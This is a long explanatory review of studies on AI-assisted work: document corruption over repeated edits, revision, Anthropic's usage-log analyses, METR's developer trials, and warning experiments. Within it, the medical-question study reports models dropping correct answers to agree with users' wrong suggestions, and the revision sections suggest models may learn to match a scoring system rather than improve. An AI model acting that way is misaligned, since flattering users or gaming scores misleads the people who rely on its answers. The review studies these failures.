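Some users give a model a finished document and ask for one change after another. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on this kind of work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

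Checking thousands of edits by hand would take too long, so the researchers chose edits that the model could undo. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense. In a separate session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model made no mistakes, this ledger would match the original.

Software then compares the two versions using rules written for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. Ten round trips make up 20 edits. The table shows how much of the original remained, and how many of the runs included at least one round trip that lowered the score by ten points or more.

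| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models tested corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. Large losses in a few round trips accounted for about 80% of the damage, and roughly half the runs with the best three models had no such losses. Someone who checks the first few edits and finds them clean could easily miss a later one that ruins the document. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 was down to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

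The better models mostly altered content, while the weaker ones mostly deleted it. A missing section is fairly easy to notice, but a changed figure in a long ledger looks just like a correct one.

Results depended on the kind and length of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models made almost no errors, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those of about 10,000. Giving it basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered its main score from 71.5% to 68.3%, although Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed system might make better use of such tools.

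The test doesn't quite match what users do. Some of the damage happens while the model is undoing an edit, and a person who only wanted the ledger split would never ask for that. Scores were also improving quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later. The newest model came out in March 2026, so 25% may overstate what the best models lose now.

Users can limit the damage by keeping the original and having software highlight the differences after each edit. This works well when the model was asked to change one paragraph, but is much less useful after a request to reorganise the whole document, which is also the kind of edit the models handled worst.

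### Asking for a better version

A user who writes "Please improve this" doesn't say what is wrong, so the model has to find the faults itself and avoid damaging the parts that were already good. The formula for a human reviewer applies here too. If every round of revision fixes the same share *q* of wrong answers and spoils the same share *r* of right ones, accuracy moves towards *q*/(*q* + *r*), wherever it started. With *q* at 40% and *r* at 5%, that level is about 89%. Revision raises accuracy that starts below this level, for example from 80% to 84% and then 86%, and lowers accuracy that starts above it, for example from 95% to 92% and then 91%. In practice the model fixes the easy errors first, so *q* probably shrinks and progress stalls sooner.

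This explains why one of the AI reviewers in Bui and Mai's study lowered accuracy and the other raised it. The first moved accuracy toward about 75% and the second toward about 84%, and the answers they reviewed started between those levels.

New evidence can both raise *q* and lower *r*. A failed test shows that a program needs fixing, and often where, and a passed test is a reason to leave the code alone. This may be why feeding error messages back to the model could improve code in the studies Garousi and colleagues reviewed. A model told only to "make it more robust" lacks this evidence and may rewrite parts that already worked.

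In *DeepInstructor*, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a generic request with specific criticism. GPT-4o mini revised research ideas over three rounds. In one version, the feedback was always "Please improve your idea". In the other, an AI system commented on the idea's novelty, importance and feasibility, drawing on 58,607 peer reviews. The average score rose by 0.068 with the generic request and by 0.121 with the criticism.

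The specific criticism produced almost twice the gain of the generic request, but both gains are tiny if the scores ran from 0 to 10, as seems likely. The system that wrote the criticism may also have done the scoring, in which case some of the gain could come from the model learning to match that system's scoring. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained 0.203 with the same kind of criticism. The researchers didn't try the generic request on GPT-4o, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the criticism.

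Correct information doesn't guarantee a correct revision either. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT-4o write six research proposals, checked every reference by hand and told the model about the errors over several rounds. Two proposals had no errors at first, and one with errors didn't improve. In the other three, the share of correct references rose from 40% to 80%, from 80% to 100%, and from 39% to 44%. The last of these had 18 references at the start, so about ten were probably still wrong after the corrections. Six proposals from an old model are weak evidence of how often corrections fail, but they show that users should check whether the model has made the corrections they asked for.

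The proposals' writing scores also rose, by 4% to 11%. But the scores came from automatic tools such as Grammarly, and the researchers had given the model those same scores as feedback. The model may have learned only how to get higher scores from these tools.

### When the user suggests another answer

When a user doubts an answer but has no new evidence, a good model would keep the answer if it is right and change it if it is wrong. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. The user then suggested the remaining wrong options one at a time, each time asking whether the model wanted to keep its answer or switch.

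In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept to it. In a third, the model had rejected one wrong option and then heard either the right answer or another wrong one. These are some of the results for the hardest questions, which came from real cases published in medical journals:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B |
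|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all options shown at once | 78.5% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 60.7% |
| Right answer kept to the end | 76.2% | 52.5% | 37.8% | 12.8% |
| "None of the above" kept to the end | 49.0% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 12.8% |
| Switched from "none" to a right suggestion | 92.9% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 47.2% |
| Switched from "none" to a wrong suggestion | 20.1% | 53.0% | 59.7% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.2 was good at keeping right answers but much worse at maintaining that none of the options was right. This matters for patients who keep suggesting explanations for a symptom when none of them fits, because each suggestion is another chance for the model to switch to a wrong answer. The test counted a single wrong switch as a failure for the whole conversation.

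The last two rows show how much a user can learn from the model's agreement. Suppose a user suggests a diagnosis that is as likely to be right as wrong, and the model drops "none of the above" to accept it. With GPT-5.2, the suggestion then has about an 82% chance of being right (92.9 out of 92.9 + 20.1). With GPT-4o the chance is 64%, and with Qwen3 32B it is still 50%, so the user learns nothing from its agreement. On easier questions from a medical licensing exam, the chance with GPT-5.2 was about 96%.

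This experiment measures how models respond to suggestions rather than to pressure, because the user never insisted or gave reasons. The models had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway. The models tested are no longer the newest, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that models are becoming harder to sway, at least in some model families.

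Models can also hold to a wrong answer too firmly, as GPT-4 often did when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged its analysis. The tasks may explain the difference, because switching is easy on a medical question with a list of options, while a long business analysis contains plenty of material that a model can use to support its first answer. In both cases, the user needs to look at the reasons. A consultant who asked GPT-4 which interview notes supported its conclusion could at least have checked its answer against the originals.

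## Records of real conversations and coding sessions

Unlike most of the experiments on revision, usage logs record real people working on their own tasks. But nobody planted errors in these conversations, so researchers usually don't know which of the AI's answers were wrong. They can count how often people question an answer, but without knowing which answers were wrong, they can't calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

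### How a model reads the logs

Researchers use a language model to label conversations because there are too many for people to read. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does this with its Anthropic Insights tool. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, a researcher asks a question about the conversations, such as what kind of advice the user wants, and Claude answers it for each one. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. This protects users' privacy, but a badly worded question can lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read them to check.

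Even a correct label covers only what is in the transcript, which doesn't show whether the user checked the result elsewhere or kept it.

Four of the studies below come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that people do well with its own product. It has also published some unflattering results, and in spring 2026 it let three outside teams study roughly 250,000 conversations. Its contracts allowed it to review their findings only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could compare the resulting labels with the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, which are less casual.

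### Iteration and questioning

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, February 2026) covers 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal or checking a fact, as present or absent in each conversation. The behaviours come from a list of 24 that Anthropic and two professors regard as signs of skilled use. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat.

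Users built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations, instead of accepting the first reply and moving on to a new task. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%. Anthropic had already excluded conversations without several exchanges, so the 85.7% isn't a rate for all use of Claude.

| | Conversations with iteration | Conversations without |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the goal before asking for help | 54.5% | 30.9% |
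| Gave examples of good work | 44.4% | 21.8% |
| Specified a format | 32.4% | 16.1% |
| Pointed out missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% |

People who iterated were more than five times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, but part of this link follows almost directly from how the two behaviours are defined. Someone who writes "that doesn't follow from your last answer" is both questioning the reasoning and building on the previous reply. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any behaviour. Neither point easily explains why people who iterated were more likely to state their goal first, so these users or their tasks probably differed from the start.

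Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether one behaviour causes another. It still advises users to treat the first reply as a starting point and ask follow-up questions. This may be good advice, but the figures don't show that iterating improves users' judgement, and controlled tests have found that long conversations can make answers worse.

The report also says that conversations with iteration had "2.67 additional fluency behaviors", roughly double the 1.33 in the others. "Additional" could mean 2.67 behaviours besides iteration itself, or 2.67 more than the other group, which would make 4. The published percentages settle the question. The rates for the ten behaviours other than iteration add up to 247.4%, an average of 2.47 per conversation. Weighting the two groups by size gives:

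- if 2.67 is the average: 0.857 × 2.67 + 0.143 × 1.33 = 2.48
- if 2.67 is the difference: 0.857 × 4.00 + 0.143 × 1.33 = 3.62

Only the first fits, so the two groups averaged 2.67 and 1.33 behaviours, a difference of 1.34.

### When Claude produces a document or a program

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

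| | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Stated the goal before asking for help | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People gave more instructions and asked for more changes when Claude was making something, but they visibly checked less. Repeated requests for changes are therefore an unreliable sign of scrutiny, since someone can ask for six changes to a report's layout without asking where its figures came from.

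Anthropic offers three explanations. People may see no need to question work that looks finished. Facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing an app's buttons. Or people may be testing the result outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

The third explanation is quite plausible for programs. Someone who asks for a web page can open it and click on everything, which is often a better test than asking Claude to explain itself, and the transcript would show no sign of this unless something broke. The explanation is less convincing for written reports, which nobody can run. Anthropic's published comparison groups programs and documents together, but separate figures would help. If checking fell only for programs, the likelier reason would be that users test them outside the conversation. A similar fall for factual reports would suggest that users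 check less because the output looks finished.

### Asking for evidence and disputing answers

Biswas and Lin used public records, so other researchers can read the conversations they classified. Their study covers 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some come from WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations collected, and the rest come from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that users shared publicly. The latest conversations date from October 2025, so they involve older models.

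In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these. A language model assigned the labels, and a human coder who couldn't see them reviewed a sample. The coder agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" and 81% of the "accepting". The sample wasn't designed to measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

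The 28.7% is higher than the rate in the *AI Fluency Index*, in which users questioned the reasoning in 15.8% of conversations, even though a whole conversation offers more opportunities to do so than a single reply. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Biswas and Lin excluded exchanges with nothing to check and counted any correction or competing answer as a challenge. Neither figure shows whether users questioned the wrong answers. If 10% of answers were wrong, users could have questioned 28.7% of all answers and still missed every error.

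The gap between the 31.9% of answers that appealed to research, experts or another authority and the 1.33% that included a web address is also less certain than it looks. Software identified the appeals by searching for typical phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers, only 67% contained an appeal. At that rate, the 31.9% would fall to about 21%, though the software may also have missed some appeals. The saved records omit some sources too. Only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search service that displays its sources, had a web address in the text, so users may have seen many more sources than the records contain.

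Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 1.7 times as likely to check it and about 1.9 times as likely to challenge it when it included a web address. Links may give people something to check, or they may be more common in answers to disputed questions. The ratios for expressions of uncertainty were much smaller, at 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. Together, the features of an answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.55).

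Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Users challenged 34.6% of answers that came right after one they had challenged, compared with 10.1% of those that came right after one they had accepted. About three-quarters of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, so most of it comes from differences between conversations, not from people becoming more watchful after catching a mistake. Heavily questioned conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), where there may be less to dispute.

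### Newer and longer-standing users

If people learn to use AI well, those who have used it for longer should get better results. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They also made fewer personal requests and brought Claude more tasks that require a higher level of education. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

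These adjustments make it unlikely that longer-standing users did better only because they chose easier tasks, but they can't show that the same people improved. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have quit. Suppose half of new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and half in 70%, for an average of 60%, and nobody gets better. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second have quit six months later, the average among those who remain will still rise to about 64%.

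Anthropic describes the result as consistent with learning by doing and gives both alternatives. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, was less cautious in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026). He said the analysis shows that "you can develop skills that make you better" at getting value from AI. To establish that, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time, including those who leave.

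### Expertise in coding sessions

Claude Code is a coding agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself after the user gives it an instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. Each rating applies only to the task in the transcript, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catch a case the script mishandles.

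Claude also judged each session's outcome. In a verified success, the user seems to have achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved set of code changes) or the user's confirmation. Troubled sessions contain evidence of problems, such as errors, repeated attempts or complaints. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if Claude judged it a failure and it produced no code.

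| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions: abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

The figures come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts.

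Users with more expertise also had more to review. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and about 600 words for a novice.

### When one transcript supplies both measurements

Because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, the method could produce some of the link between them. Suppose two people with equal knowledge ask for the same program, and Claude writes it correctly for both, but only one asks Claude to run tests. That request raises the person's expertise rating, and the passing tests make the session a verified success. The other session ends without hard evidence, so it doesn't count as a verified success. Claude may also rate instructions as more precise when it can see that they worked.

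The published figures are compatible with this problem. Dividing the rate of verified success by the rate of at least partial success gives about 19% for novices and 30% to 36% for users rated intermediate or higher. So among sessions that at least partly succeeded, novices' sessions were less likely to count as verified successes. Novices may have succeeded less completely or asked for fewer tests.

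Testing habits can't explain the whole pattern, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. But that measure depends on Claude's impression of the same conversation. Abandonment is a slightly more independent measure, because software automatically records whether a session produced any code. Anthropic reports that another strong model agreed with its labels in most sessions, but this doesn't remove the circularity if both models read the same text.

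Occupation is a useful comparison because Claude inferred it from different clues, such as project files and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This gap is much smaller than the one between novices and experts, although a person's job is a rough guide to their expertise in a particular task. Managers had the highest rate of any large group. Anthropic suggests they may be better at directing an agent, or just more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

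Researchers could avoid this circularity by rating expertise from the user's first message alone and measuring success outside the conversation. Public records make this possible on a smaller scale. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions, links them to the resulting commits, and records who or what wrote each line. Researchers could use it to see whether a user's project kept the code, though kept code isn't necessarily correct. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, so they may be unusually keen users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat* with 14,789 from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

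Expertise probably does help, since trials that recorded people's experience separately from their results also suggest this. But the Claude Code figures are a poor guide to how much it helps.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

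Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on the fact that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

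Both descriptions fit the data, so the data can't show whether supervision got better or worse. Users can approve an action with one click, and the log doesn't record whether they read the action first. An interruption helps only if it comes at the right moment, and the study didn't count the errors that users let through. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and they may use automatic approval because they have finally changed an inconvenient default setting.

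Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if they do so for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%).

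Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude judged those successes too. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than users give them, but it sells an agent and so benefits from that conclusion.

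Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses let users correct the plan, but they may not make users read the result more closely. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time on its answers and accepted more faulty ones.

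Anthropic cautions that these habits may not carry over to fields where work is harder to check than software. People there may take longer to stop approving each step, or may need to supervise agents differently.

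## Surveys and self-estimates set against measured results

People learn from using AI only if they can tell when it has helped. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot saves them an hour a day has little reason to change how they use it. Researchers often ask users about benefits like this because surveys are inexpensive, but a few studies have also measured the benefits.

### Estimating a test score

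In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right, and how many they would have got right without AI. The table compares these estimates with their real scores and with the scores of 3,543 people who solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

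| | With AI | Without AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' estimates | 16.5 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Measured scores | 13.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

Participants were right that AI improved their scores, but they overestimated both the scores and the improvement. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, so they would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

A second experiment, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. People with AI estimated 17.1 and scored 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and scored 9.7. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so AI raised scores without making self-assessment noticeably better or worse. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, headlined its account of the work *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

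People don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants slightly underestimated their final test scores on average. Any difference between those who had used AI and those who hadn't could be due to chance.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to which ones needed rechecking. In the first law-exam experiment, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, for an AUC of 0.62.

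People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlation may also arise because people who rate themselves generously on one question do so on the next. Still, there was no sign that technical knowledge improved either scores or self-assessment.

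### Do weaker performers still overestimate themselves most?

In the Dunning–Kruger effect, named after two psychologists, people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves most, while the best may underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with AI. In the raw scores it seems to survive, since the lowest-scoring group in the first experiment overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But people near the top of a scale have less room to overestimate, so the researchers used a statistical model:

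estimated share of right answers = Φ((*θ* + *b*)/*σ*)

Here *θ* is skill, *b* is a bias that the whole group shares, and Φ (the normal distribution function) turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. When *σ* is above 1, estimates follow skill only loosely and drift towards half marks, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. That is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Without AI, *b* was 0.23 and *σ* was 1.78. With AI, *b* was 0.45 and *σ* was 1.01. Putting these values into the formula gives:

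| Typical score at this skill level | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 11 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, strong performers underestimate themselves. With AI, everyone overestimates.

One likely reason is that scores achieved with AI are a weaker measure of the person's own ability. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored above 16. The researchers classified 59% as relying heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

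Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, criticises the popular claim that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect stronger. The claim rests on the assumption that people's work reflects their ability, but with AI a novice can produce expert-looking work. Koch proposes tracking people's output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration separately. This is a sensible correction, though the paper has no new data. Koch also says that the gap between real and self-assessed performance widens with AI, but this did not happen in the second law-exam experiment.

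### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known mismatch between belief and measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 246 real tasks done by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

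| | Effect of AI on completion time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, and even the low end contradicts the developers' belief. Experts were further off than the developers. Those in economics predicted time savings of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

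The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long tasks took, so they had a fair idea of which ones would be long. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare the AI's help with. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, and they may have assumed that easier work was also faster, though the evidence on this is unclear.

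Developers also reported the measured times themselves, by writing down how long each task had taken. The researchers could check many of these entries against the recordings. People can apparently record the time they spent much more accurately than they can estimate the time they would otherwise have spent.

The developers worked on large projects that they already knew well and that had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might save plenty of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

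### Why the 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR's estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged.

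Both new estimates are consistent with AI having no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only about 17%.

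METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task took, so even this simpler kind of self-report became less reliable.

METR believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, or having each developer work entirely with or without AI. The update doesn't report the average time developers thought they had saved, so it can't show whether their self-estimates have become more accurate.

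### What workers say about critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported some critical thinking in 59% of them. The odds of reporting critical thinking were half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale. The odds were 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output.

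These links don't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People may be most confident in it for tasks it does well, where less checking is reasonable.

The survey also gives little evidence of how well people catch errors, because the researchers didn't score any of the AI's output. In 55% of the ratings for evaluation and quality checking, workers said these tasks took less effort with AI. They may have checked just as well with the AI's help, handed the checking over to it, or checked less. Lee and colleagues add that some participants confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking.

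Even a perfect measure of users' effort would be a poor guide to how well they detect errors. Running a program's tests takes seconds and can expose a serious fault, while several of the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages left dangerous mistakes in them. Users also can't report errors they didn't notice.

The survey is more useful for learning how people check AI outputs and why they don't. One nurse, for example, compared a ChatGPT-written leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Forty-four participants mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota, and 58 described obstacles to checking the AI's answers, such as not knowing the subject. An employer could act on these survey responses without knowing how often anyone catches errors.

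### Twice the output, but no more reverts

Employers can also measure what teams produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

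Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and linked AI use to about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of it AI caused. The typical pull request also grew larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

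Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, grew 1.4 times per developer, but their share of pull requests fell slightly because all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The lower share is evidence against a sudden increase in changes bad enough for colleagues to remove. It is much weaker evidence that quality held up, because teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

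Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. If the share of faulty changes rose from 4% to 6%, for example, but the share of those that colleagues noticed and reverted fell from half to a third, the revert rate would stay at 2% of all changes.

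*Vibe Coding* cites figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output gains persisted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Writing more code would by itself raise the number of bugs per developer, but it shouldn't raise the number of incidents per pull request.

Self-estimates can easily miss the extra work that AI use creates for other people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. A developer there could truthfully say that AI saved them an hour, even if a colleague then spent an hour reviewing the result.

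### Which self-reports are useful

People answer most reliably about things they observed directly, and least reliably when they have to imagine what would have happened without AI.

| Question | What the answer is good for |
|---|---|
| How long did this task take? | Measuring speed, if people record it promptly and do one task at a time |
| Which tasks will take longest? | Rough planning |
| What did you check, and what stopped you checking more? | Finding habits and obstacles, but not catch rates |
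| Was the tool helpful? | Judging whether people will keep using it, but not the quality of their work: users of Kewenig and colleagues' planning aid wrote better briefs but rated the AI less helpful |
| How sure are you of this answer? | A weak hint about what to recheck: Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident when the chatbot would give a wrong answer as when it would give a right one |
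| How much time did AI save you, or how many errors did you catch? | Learning what people believe |

Users who want to know whether AI saves them time can run a small version of METR's trial. They list their tasks in advance, flip a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and record how long it takes, including any later corrections. With fewer than a few dozen tasks, they could detect only a large difference.

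## Experiments on warnings, feedback and checking aids

Warnings, source links and fact-checking buttons might help users judge an AI's answers better, even when they can't tell from experience whether the AI has helped them. In many experiments on these aids, people accepted fewer wrong answers. That doesn't prove their judgement improved, because people who distrust every answer also accept fewer wrong ones.

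Suppose an AI is right 80 times in 100 and a user rejects 10% of its answers at random. If a warning makes the user reject 30% at random, the catch rate rises from 10% to 30%, but so does the false alarm rate. The user rejects four more wrong answers and 16 more right ones. An aid improves judgement only if it widens the gap between the two rates, and only experiments with both right and wrong answers can test that.

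### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with 616 participants in total. Participants judged whether a patient had a fictional disease by deciding whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 pictures. It mislabelled ten, all with the same 60–40 split of colours, and labelled the other 50 correctly, including ten with the reverse split. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

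| What participants read about the AI | Catch rate | False alarm rate on mirror-image pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nothing about errors | 71% | 5% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 80% | 6% |
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% |
| Second experiment: nothing about errors | 70% | 6% |
| Second experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 83% | 6% |
| Third experiment: nothing about errors | 65% | 3% |
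| Third experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 68% | 5% |

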